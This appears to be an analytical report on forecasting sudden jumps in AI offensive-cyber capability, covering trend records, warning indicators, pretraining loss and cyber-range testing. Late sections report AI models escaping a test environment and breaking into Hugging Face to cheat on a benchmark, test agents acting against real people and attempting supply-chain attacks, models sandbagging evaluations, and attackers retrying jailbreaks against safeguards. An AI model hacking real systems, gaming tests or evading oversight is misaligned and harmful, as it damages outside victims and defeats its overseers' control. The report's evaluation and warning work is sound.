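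In a 2026 survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, 42 specialists answered questions on cybersecurity. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 88% expected AI to bring significant or transformational gains for defence. Yet 57% thought attackers would gain in the near term, according to IST's *AI and the Future of National Security*. Neither answer includes a date or a quantity, so nobody will be able to check whether it was right.

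Forecasters have clearly underestimated AI hacking ability. The evidence that they overestimate near-term damage is much weaker, and comes mainly from predictions by commentators and vendors rather than from panels that gave probabilities. Too few questions about damage have been settled to say more. A government that discounts all warnings about AI because predicted attacks did not arrive would be using the record on damage to judge forecasts of ability, which have usually been too low.

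### How each method behaves when a jump occurs

A curve fitted to past results misses a sudden jump by the full size of the jump. It also adjusts slowly afterwards, because the new point is only one among many. For example, adding Mythos Preview to METR's software data barely shortened the estimated doubling time. Slow adjustment helps if the new point is a fluke. The method of Pimpale and colleagues has another weakness, because it predicts hacking scores from a model's general popularity with users. If a model improved far more at exploits than at conversation, the forecast would barely change.

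Experts can use information that isn't in a trend curve. For example, OpenAI's staff could see the company's unfinished models when it issued its December 2025 warning. The *AI 2027* scenario also described how hacking skill might arise as a by-product of training models to write code and browse the web. *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the scenario's timelines, noted that this closely matched Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview.

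Expert judgement tends to follow recent news. During 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland pushed back their dates for AI that could replace the best programmers. In April 2026, they moved those dates about a year and a half earlier. After Mythos Preview, FutureSearch moved its own date from 2032 to 2031. Each change may have been reasonable, but an official who relied on these dates would have relaxed in the months before the jump.

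Panels reduce the effect of any one person's mood, and they usually publish the median forecast. Suppose 15 of 100 panellists expect the next model to be a year ahead of the trend and the other 85 expect it to be on the trend. The median will be on the trend, and readers won't learn about the 15. Panels could avoid this by asking each member for the probability of a result far above the trend and publishing the average. The organisers could also check for newer results before giving respondents a starting figure, which would have helped with Cybench and taken almost no effort.

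### Keeping a record of deviations

A trend line cannot predict when progress will depart from it, but the errors of past forecasts can be used to estimate how often such departures occur. Pimpale and colleagues measured some of these errors by fitting their method to older models and testing it on newer ones. Across six general tests, the typical error for leading models was 9.5 percentage points. The error on Cybench was 16 points. If errors followed a bell curve, an upward error that large would happen about one time in 20. The true chance is probably higher, because the backtest covered only 38 models and no hacking tests.

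A better record would have an entry for every leading model, which someone writes before the results are out. For Mythos Preview, using figures that were available by the end of March 2026, it might have looked like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test and conditions | AI Security Institute time horizon, 80% success, 2.5 million tokens per task |
| Rule | Start from 16 minutes in late September 2025 and double every 4.7 months |
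| Forecast for early April | About 40 minutes |
| Result, added later | At least eight hours, from six tasks |
| Deviation | About 17 months ahead, with wide error bars |

Jumps are better measured in months of progress than in percentage points. Todd notes that, on a steady trend, a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, and scores near 100% have little room to rise. The test also has to be chosen in advance. Epoch AI's index put the same model about seven months ahead, so someone who chose between the two tests afterwards could make the jump look large or small.

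Record-keepers should leave old entries unchanged. When the AI Security Institute shortened its estimated doubling time, it described the past more accurately, but recalculating earlier forecasts with the new figure would erase the differences between forecasts and outcomes that the record is meant to preserve.

Suppose that by January 2026 the record covered 12 leading models and no jumps, meaning that no model was more than six months ahead of the forecast. A standard correction for small samples adds one to the number of jumps and two to the number of models, so the estimated chance of a jump from the next model would be one in 14, or about 7%. If companies were due to release four leading models by the summer, the chance of at least one jump would be about 26%. If the thirteenth model then made a jump, the estimate for each new release would rise to two in 15, or about 13%.

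These figures rest on the doubtful assumption that releases are independent. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both came out above the trend in the same month, perhaps because rival companies use similar methods. If jumps tend to cluster, the chance of at least one over four releases is lower, but a jump by one company makes another more likely. The rate may also change as AI does more of the research that produces new models. Still, officials could have planned around a 26% chance of a jump of more than six months by the summer, and anyone could have checked the forecast in September.

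## Which indicators would give early notice

A record of past deviations might show that about one leading model in 14 jumps ahead of the trend, but not which one will. Predicting which one requires looking for events that usually come before a jump and rarely happen otherwise. American intelligence agencies have looked for such signs of war since about 1948, when analysts began listing what the Soviet Union would probably do before it attacked. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) explains how they did this. Cynthia Grabo, who specialised in warning for the American government from 1949 to 1980, wrote the original version as a classified textbook in the early 1970s.

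### Working backwards from the event

Before a country goes to war, it must at least supply its forces, move or alert them, and order them to attack. It will probably also prepare its public, and if it expects a long war, it may redirect part of its economy. Analysts break each preparation down into items that someone in the field could observe, so "mobilization of manpower" becomes a dozen entries. They base these items on logic, history, the country's military doctrine, and its conduct in recent crises. Grabo thought theory could not replace the experience of a real crisis. American analysts refined their lists of Soviet indicators after watching the preparations for the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia.

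Even a major mobilisation may involve only a small fraction of the actions on an indicator list, and good intelligence will detect only some of those. In 1962 the Soviet Union assembled thousands of troops and several missile units for Cuba, and Western agencies noticed nothing until the force was at sea. Grabo would still list actions that analysts are unlikely to detect, because a source may turn up by luck. Agencies also used to sort indicators by how long before an attack they should appear, but mostly gave this up. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia had mobilised more than three months earlier, while the preparations for crushing the Hungarian revolt in 1956 took a few days.

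Grabo warned most firmly against ticking off indicators on a list. She wrote that this "has never produced warning, and it never will", because a few facts can matter more than dozens of others. She recommended a chronology instead, in which the analyst records every unusual event under the date it happened, not the date someone reported it, and includes actions by the analyst's own side that might explain the enemy's behaviour. If several preparations began in the same week, they may result from a single decision.

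She also warned against being reassured by a good record in quiet times. Analysts who report that everything is normal are usually right, but only because things are normal about 95% of the time. An office that predicted "no jump" in AI hacking ability every quarter could have an equally good record without looking at any evidence.

Parts of Grabo's method don't suit AI. She thought an extraordinary build-up of forces was often the best single sign that an enemy meant to attack. In AI, the build-up of ability is itself the event to warn of, and it can happen without anyone intending it. Analysts of AI hacking also have few real cases to learn from, only those from the spring of 2026, whereas Grabo could compare Korea, Hungary, Berlin, Cuba and Czechoslovakia.

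### An indicator list for loss of control

In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology applied the method to another AI danger, loss of control, in which a system goes beyond its authorised limits and its operators can no longer stop or reverse the results. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in behaviour. It distinguishes an indicator, a behaviour that would in theory point to loss of control, from an indication, documented evidence that the behaviour is occurring.

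They also define warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, researchers have seen indications only in experiments. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator. Level 3 covers a consistent pattern of incidents. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, strategic concealment, measurable harm, or at least three indicators in a single case. At level 5, the means of control have failed.

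The distinction between indicator and indication applies well to hacking. "A model can write working exploits for a current browser" is an indicator, and the 181 exploits that Mythos Preview wrote for Firefox are an indication. A scale that rises from laboratory results to repeated real incidents would also be useful, though some events would be hard to place on it. In July, for example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a real company, while taking a test.

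The seven indicators are less useful for this purpose. Six of them mostly concern a model's tendencies rather than its hacking ability, and even a perfectly obedient model could be dangerous if it obeyed a criminal. The other indicator, unauthorised acquisition of resources, is more relevant because a model may have to hack to get them.

According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, all seven behaviours have already appeared somewhere. Another appearance therefore gives little new information unless the indicator specifies how often, or under what conditions, the behaviour has to occur. The same is true of "an AI system finds an unknown flaw", which has been happening since 2024. A useful version would name the software, the budget and the number of flaws. Counting overlapping indicators separately is also risky, because a model that schemes to avoid being shut down will probably deceive someone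 along the way, and that single episode would meet three indicators.

### How far an indicator should move an estimate

An indicator's likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing it if a jump is coming, divided by the chance of seeing it if no jump is coming. Suppose the chance of a jump next quarter is 5%, and an indicator appears in 70% of quarters with a jump and 10% of quarters without one. Its likelihood ratio is seven. Of 1,000 such quarters, 50 would have a jump, and the indicator would appear in 35 of them. It would also appear in 95 of the 950 quarters without a jump. A jump would therefore accompany 35 of its 130 appearances, or about 27%.

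Nearly three-quarters of these alerts would still be false. If a second, independent indicator with the same ratio also appeared, the chance of a jump would rise to about 72%. If an analyst looked for the first indicator and didn't find it, the estimated chance would fall from 5% to about 1.7%.

The estimate of 72% assumes that the two indicators are independent. If both instead depend on the same general improvement in a company's models, then once the first has appeared, the second might follow in 90% of the quarters with a jump and 60% of those without. The second would then be only one and a half times as likely to appear if a jump is coming, and seeing it would raise the estimate from 27% to about 36%. An analyst who treated the two as independent would be far too confident.

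The starting estimate also matters. If one of the last 13 leading models had made a jump, a forecaster might put the chance for the next release at 13%, and the first indicator alone would raise it to about 52%. Whether 27% or 52% is high enough to justify a warning depends on how damaging a false alarm would be.

Nobody can yet measure these ratios for AI hacking. Only Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have clearly broken the trend on the AI Security Institute's tests, and both did so in the same month. Even if they count as two separate jumps, an indicator that precedes only half of all jumps would have a 25% chance of preceding both. False-alarm rates are a little easier to estimate because there have been more quiet quarters than jumps. But an indicator with a 10% false-alarm rate would still have about a 28% chance of giving no false alarms in 12 quiet quarters. For now, analysts have to estimate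 the ratios by judgement, and they should write down their estimates in advance and revise them.

### Candidates for AI hacking

Before attackers can use a much stronger model, a company has to train it. Then the company has to release it, thieves have to steal it, or a rival has to match it. Each stage leaves some evidence. The lead times below end at a model's release and are rough, because they are based mainly on the events of 2026. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model that is still in training.

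| Indicator | Lead time | Who can observe it | Likely false positives | Ease of concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success per step on long attacks | One model generation, often a few months | Developers and testing institutes | Steady progress, which also raises it | Low for released models |
| Gains from larger computing budgets | Up to about ten months | Anyone who can pay for the runs | Gains from repeated guessing that do not carry over to real targets | Low for released models |
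| General software time horizons | Months, but very imprecise | METR and other evaluators | Progress in programming without progress in exploits | Low for released models |
| Results from training checkpoints | Weeks to months | The developer and anyone it admits | General gains that do not extend to hacking | High |
| Investment in cyber training tasks | Perhaps six months or more | The developer and its suppliers | Defensive products, or training that fails | High |
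| Success of exploits against current defences | About six weeks if the developer tests early | The developer and testers with access | Tests with some protections switched off | High before release |
| Recorded flaws | None; they appear weeks or months late | Anyone | More searching, or new counting rules | Low, apart from flaws awaiting a patch |
| Time from disclosure to attack | None | Security companies and government agencies | Exploit code that researchers have published | Medium, because attackers hide |
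| Adoption by hostile states | None for the jump, some for later attacks | AI companies and intelligence agencies | States trying out tools that do not help them | High, especially with open-weight models |

The last three rows list consequences of a jump. They would help confirm one or warn of wider damage, but an office that relied on them would notice the jump only once attacks were under way.

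An AI system's success rate on each step of an attack helps an analyst foresee when whole attacks will begin to work, which merits a warning in itself. It does not help the analyst foresee a break in the trend.

Outsiders can inexpensively preview what AI models will soon be able to do by giving current models larger token budgets. In the Lyptus study, a fivefold increase in tokens improved results about as much as ten months of ordinary progress, so a run with the larger budget shows roughly what models will achieve with the smaller one ten months later. The preview is imperfect because extra tokens may not help with a step that a model cannot do at all. But it requires no cooperation from the developer, and if extra tokens help each new model more than the last, that might show that longer attacks are coming within reach.

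General ability has been rising too steadily to give notice of a particular jump. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its general index to April 2024, two years before Mythos Preview, and finds a smaller acceleration in METR's time horizons that October. Growth was therefore faster both before the jump and during the many quarters without one, so its likelihood ratio for any single quarter is close to one. Faster growth was still a good reason to expect stronger hacking models eventually. Pimpale and colleagues used general ability to forecast Cybench scores, but their forecast underestimated the size of the rise.

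Tracking investment in training tasks for hacking would probably not have given warning of Mythos Preview, since Anthropic says it did not explicitly train the model to hack. It might reveal a company deliberately building a hacking model, if anyone could see the spending. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every computing job with its purpose, data and chip time, and publish totals by category. They want to verify a slowdown in AI development, and they think auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. The same logs could include a category for hacking exercises.

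The most informative indicator is probably an exploit test run on a late checkpoint, with the same targets and budget each time. Anthropic's Firefox test would be a good choice because it clearly separated Mythos Preview from Opus 4.6. Grabo's advice to list actions that analysts are unlikely to detect applies here, since officials who cannot see a checkpoint can still know which result to ask for.

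Companies have reasons to hide such evidence even when they don't mean to deceive anyone. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic when it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Outsiders also learn about new models late. In early December Anthropic published a chart with three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above the company's best public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site.

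Several indicators in the table also have a common cause. A better underlying model would raise success per step, software time horizons and checkpoint results together, so an analyst should count a rise in all three as little more than one piece of evidence. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes publishing a different kind of measure, covering how much of its AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. A rising share of automated research would suggest that jumps may become more frequent, but it would not help much in predicting when the next one will come.

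### Training compute and pretraining loss

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is an attractive indicator because a company has to commit the chips before the model exists. California's AI safety law, SB 53, already uses it to define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

Figures published on 4 December 2026 by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, suggest that the threshold of 10²⁶ operations is poorly placed. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer operations than that to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.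 Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, said that people often overestimate the computing power used for the company's models. An outside analyst applying the threshold would therefore also have been relying on poor estimates.

Compute might still have given warning of the jump, despite these figures. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN in a comment, pointed out that "most" allows for Mythos having used more than 10²⁶ operations. If it did, and ordinary models did not, crossing that threshold would have been a fairly good warning sign in 2026.

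The absence of training runs above the compute threshold is much less reassuring, because models trained below it have advanced the frontier. Suppose a run above the threshold occurs in 30% of quarters with a jump in hacking ability and 10% of quarters without one. Seeing such a run would raise the estimated chance of a jump from 5% to about 14%, but seeing none would lower it only to about 4%. A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given level of ability fell to a third each year, a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model two years later with about 10²⁵ operations. Relying on a fixed threshold would be similar to the mistake American analysts made when they relied on ore surveys to predict when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb.

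Pretraining loss measures the model more directly. It shows how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training and before reinforcement learning, so lower is better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies track pretraining loss and agree on limits based partly on it. He argued that surprising new abilities come mainly from the kind of progress it measures.

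*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally that same February, and GPT-5.5 followed in April. The timing is suggestive, and these events would appear close together in a chronology like Grabo's. But OpenAI did not publish the data until November, and even its own staff could not have fitted the steeper line in February, because it depends on later models.

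Loss also doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of ability. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 scored worse than o3 despite having a better loss. Loss is even harder to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which makes each token easier to predict and the loss per token look better.

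If one company measures loss on the same text each time, an unexpected fall would be a sensible reason to run the exploit test early, but it could not show by itself that the next model would be good at hacking. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" as losses reach about 0.68 to 0.7, but admits not knowing what they will be.

### From a test score to an estimate of harm

An official warned of a likely jump will want to know how much damage it could do. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents models that connect test scores to damage for nine types of attack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. For example, 100 groups that each make ten attempts a year, with a 5% chance of success and $1 million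 of damage per success, would cause about $50 million of damage a year.

Murray and colleagues estimate an attack's chance of success by dividing the attack into stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Help with only one stage may do little to raise that chance. If an attack has five stages and each succeeds 60% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 8% of the time. Raising one stage to 90% increases that to about 12%, while raising all five increases it to 59%.

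Murray and colleagues first estimated each quantity for attackers without AI. They then asked how it would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks of a given difficulty in Cybench or in BountyBench, a test based on flaws that companies had paid people to find. They used a computer to sample repeatedly from the ranges in the answers and produce a range of possible damage. In seven of the nine cases, the AI systems of the time increased the expected harm, and systems that could do every task in the two tests increased it much more. No single quantity accounted for most of the rise.

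The link between a score and these quantities is weak because it is based on opinion. Nine human experts gave estimates for just one type of attack. For the others, Murray and colleagues used language models in place of experts, and one human specialist checked for implausible answers. The human experts disagreed most about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, and disagreed more as the test tasks became harder. The models often predicted smaller increases in these quantities than the human experts did, and their estimates expressed more certainty. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

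Errors in the four quantities also compound: if each is typically wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of four. A saturated test can also hide a jump in ability. Opus 4.6 had already solved nearly all of Cybench in February 2026, so an estimate of harm based on Cybench alone could hardly have risen when Mythos Preview appeared. Analysts would have had to link the estimate to a harder test, such as one that counts working exploits, and ask the experts again.

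Evaluators can strengthen one part of the chain by simulating an attack. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes exercises in which people attempt a large part of a harmful plan, some with a model and some without, so that evaluators can compare how often each group succeeds. For hacking, teams of similar skill could attack the same cyber range. Evaluators could then measure the chance of success, at least on that network, instead of relying on opinion. They would still have to guess how many criminals would use the model and which victims they would choose.

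## What capability tests detect and what they miss

Analysts of AI hacking ability get most of their evidence from tests, much as American analysts in the 1950s got theirs from photographs of airfields. On 1 December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which describes how two OpenAI models broke into the hardest cyber range AISI had built. The institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the range and that models solved it on its first use. The test detected a large advance but left little room to measure the next one.

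### How the institute tests a model

The AI Security Institute (AISI) calculates a model's time horizon by running it on short tasks, with simple software around it and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, then fitting a curve that relates success to the time a human expert would need. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* credits the method to METR. Fitting the curve requires assuming that the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time the task length doubles. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take an expert 64 minutes, and its odds halve with each doubling. Its odds on 16-minute tasks would be four to one, so its time horizon at 80% success would be 16 minutes. Its horizon at 95% success would be about 3.4 minutes, but it would still complete about 12% of eight-hour tasks.

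The two cyber ranges AISI used in the spring allowed the model up to 100 million tokens and started it with a foothold inside the network. AISI left these results out of its time horizon estimates because two ranges were too few.

### Sources of error in a time horizon

Mythos Preview's perfect record on AISI's six longest tasks shows that it is reliable on those six, but is only weak evidence about other tasks of the same length. A model that could do only 61% of all eight-hour hacking tasks would still have about a 5% chance of being able to do all six tasks chosen at random.

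AISI also has few human timings for these tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined the same weakness in METR's data on software tasks. If the human times are systematically wrong by as much as people differ from one another, the horizons change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. But the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

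Rough timings may therefore be good enough to detect a break in the trend, because a consistent error affects every model alike. An error that grows with task length is more serious. For example, if evaluators recruit stronger experts for the harder tasks, those tasks will look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR, and the size of the 2026 jump depends on these long tasks.

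Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always raise difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems. For the AI systems, tasks that take a person two minutes were almost as hard as tasks that take 30. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If hacking tasks follow the same pattern, a model could move quickly through the short tasks without unusual progress. This would explain little of the rise from 16 minutes to eight hours, because most of that rise is above 30 minutes.

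A test result can also go out of date while the model is still current. A later version of Mythos Preview doubled its success rate on The Last Ones, so a figure recorded in April under the model's name would have been wrong by May. AISI concluded that notable jumps "do not always require new model releases".

### What a fixed budget hides

The limit of 2.5 million tokens makes models comparable over time. It also keeps the test usable, because without it the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. However, the limit means that the test measures what a poorly funded attacker could do. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, 29 times the limit, and cost $168. If AISI had stopped every attempt at 2.5 million tokens, it would almost certainly have recorded 12 failures.

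Better surrounding software has a similar effect. AISI once spent two weeks improving the software around a leading model and raised its score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The improved version needed only about 13% as many tokens as a basic version to reach a 25% success rate. The consultancy Booz Allen tested models on a real network, where Claude Mythos at first led with 80 points to Grok-4.5's 49, but inexpensive additional software overturned the ranking, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk". Booz Allen advises governments on such risks and so has an interest in this conclusion, but AISI's experiment supports it.

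A warning system therefore needs two figures for each model. The score under fixed conditions shows whether progress has departed from the trend, and an estimate of the maximum score shows what a well-funded attacker could do. Two models might both score 40% under fixed conditions, while one reaches 50% and the other 90% with a large budget and good tools. If an institute published only estimates of the maximum, an increase in its testing budget could be mistaken for a jump in AI ability. It can guard against this by retesting an older model whenever it changes the budget or the software.

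AISI already does some of this. In its April tests, it allowed 2.5 million tokens on easier capture-the-flag tasks and 50 million on harder ones. AISI thinks performance on the ranges would keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, so even its largest budgets do not show the most a model can do. It describes the Zero Energy result as "a floor, not a ceiling". Models may also underperform when tested. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that dangerous abilities could go undetected as models get better at telling tests from real use.

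Tests can also overstate what AI can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with those that AI companies report for their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a good reason to distrust forecasts of AI taking over whole research projects, but a weaker reason to be calm about hacking, because success in hacking is easy to check and an attacker can try many targets and keep only the successes.

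Safeguards also reduce what most attackers can get from a model, and AISI had them disabled for Zero Energy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of ways around its hacking safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who made ten independent attempts against a 91.5% refusal rate would have about a 59% chance of getting through at least once, though repeated attempts might also alert the company.

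### Tests that run out of room

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where the strongest models in July had gained full control on about half of the flaws. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39% on a version that uses flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have seen write-ups of the older ones in training. An analyst who saw only the perfect score could not tell whether the model could also exploit much harder flaws than those in the test.

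METR has the same difficulty with software. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' AI research and development abilities are also "getting harder to measure". METR added longer tasks, on which public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, and more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI tests, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Most hacking is easier to score than test design, but some parts of a long intrusion, such as choosing what is worth stealing, also require judgement.

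Harder tests cost more. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 tasks that each take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over $1 million, excluding the cost of writing the tasks.

AISI responded by building harder ranges. One of them, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research networks. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no planted route for the attacker. AISI's only instruction to the models was to gain administrative control of the research network.

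| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

When no model in one generation can solve a cyber range and every model in the next solves it on every attempt, the range is good for detecting a jump in ability but poor for measuring its size. The Astra models' successes can't show how far their abilities exceed what the range requires. The models still differ in time and cost, so evaluators should keep recording both after a test saturates.

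The result has other limits. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. The test therefore measured moving through a network more than getting into one, and AISI plans to test the two separately. The network had automated protection but no people watching for intruders, and one important Windows defence was off for technical reasons. Even so, both Astra models built their own tools and tested their own hypotheses, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. The findings quickly led to an official warning, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

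There is less public evidence of change at CAISI, the institute's American counterpart. In July, UK AISI and CAISI published ExploitBench results for Kimi K3 and other models, with 95% confidence intervals. Using this demanding exploit test was better than relying on saturated capture-the-flag tasks, but GPT-6 Astra's perfect score means that CAISI, too, will need a harder test.

### What tests of people add

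A model's score shows what the model can do, but not who could use it to do harm. In a RAND experiment, novices and more technical people had eight hours to attempt hacking exercises and could ask the best chatbots of August 2025 for help. Participants generally struggled, and hardly anyone solved the harder exercises. The benefit from AI was not statistically significant.

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then tried the same exercises with Claude Code, a tool that lets a model run commands itself. They used Anthropic's publicly available Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, with prompts that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge. The agent solved each exercise in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers did little beyond dealing with stalled programs.

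By the autumn of 2025 Anthropic's best model could solve most of Cybench, but the first experiment found that people who used chatbots of that period gained little, which model scores could not have shown. Estimating harm requires this kind of evidence because experts disagree most about quantities such as the number of attackers.

In the second study, the researchers ran Claude Code themselves instead of testing people, and inferred that anyone who could install it would get similar results. That is plausible for these exercises, but a novice might choose a poor target or give up when a program stalls. The researchers also changed both the models and the way of using them, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Giving Claude Code to a new group of novices would help answer both questions.

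Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that a different model had left behind on a target. This endangers victims who clean up incompletely after an attack. Evaluators may also overestimate the second model if they do not reset the target between runs.

### Ability and behaviour in the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a hacking benchmark they were being tested on. They first had to escape the test environment, and they exploited flaws in both companies' systems.

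A day after the disclosure, Epoch AI argued that nobody should have been surprised that the models could do this. It pointed out that models had already taken over simulated corporate networks and that GPT-5.6 Sol had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices during Irregular's tests. Epoch AI was writing with hindsight and accepted that the details would have been hard to predict, but these results did support its conclusion about ability.

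The choice to attack was the surprise. In the tests that Epoch AI cited, evaluators had told the models to break into something. Tests like these measure whether a model can carry out an attack, but not whether it would attack a real company without being asked.

There had also been some evidence about behaviour. METR and AISI had repeatedly caught models cheating. Epoch AI mentions that when AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible hacking task, the model tried to get into the systems that ran the test. Someone who considered these incidents alongside the hacking scores might have foreseen that a model would hack to cheat, but an office that received only the scores would have had little reason to warn of it.

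Behaviour also takes more runs to measure. Ten runs are enough to show that a model usually completes a range. But if a model attacks an outsider in one run out of 1,000, ten runs will miss this 99% of the time, and evaluators would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They can improve their chances by creating situations where misbehaviour is more likely, such as tasks the model cannot solve honestly.

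In August, AISI reported that agents in one of its own hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. It then paused its riskiest hacking tests and was ready to resume most testing around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had restricted internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs the tests. Gooding describes similar violations by a later model in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

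These precautions were justified, but they made it harder to warn of new abilities. The pause halted collection of the most relevant evidence for weeks, and an agent without internet access is less like a real attacker.

### A testing regime aimed at surprise

Most capability tests help a company decide whether to release a particular model. Tests meant to reduce surprise should start earlier, continue longer and include tasks that models are expected to fail.

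| Element | Suggested rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Run a short exploit test on training checkpoints every month, and again before wide internal use | Outsiders need the developer's cooperation |
| Budget | Report a fixed-budget score and a best effort | The best effort is still a lower bound |
| Reserve tasks | Always keep a set that no current model can do | Some of the tasks may be impossible |
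| Defended ranges | Add active defenders, and score detection as well as success | Results depend on the defenders' skill |
| Tests after release | Repeat every quarter and after major changes to the model or its tools | Old results need frequent correction |
| Publication | Report the forecast, result and deviation for every leading model | Developers may withhold evidence |

Frequent testing is affordable, but hard tasks are scarce. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median price, 12 runs of Zero Energy cost about $2,000, which is little compared with five months of building.

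A range that takes five months to build and should last another year has to remain too hard for the best models for 17 months. If the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, the range must be about 12 times as long as the longest task they can complete when building starts. If the length doubles every 3.6 months, as METR now estimates for its mostly software tasks, the range must be about 26 times as long. Timing humans on such tasks would soon become impractical.

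Irregular's FrontierCyber offers a way around this, because breaking into a real system demonstrates a model's ability without any human timing. Human difficulty labels are unreliable, however. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges marked hard but only 30% of those marked medium. Evaluators should therefore choose reserve tasks by trying them on current models, although a challenge that no model can solve may have no solution. They should also score intermediate stages, to see a model getting closer before it succeeds.

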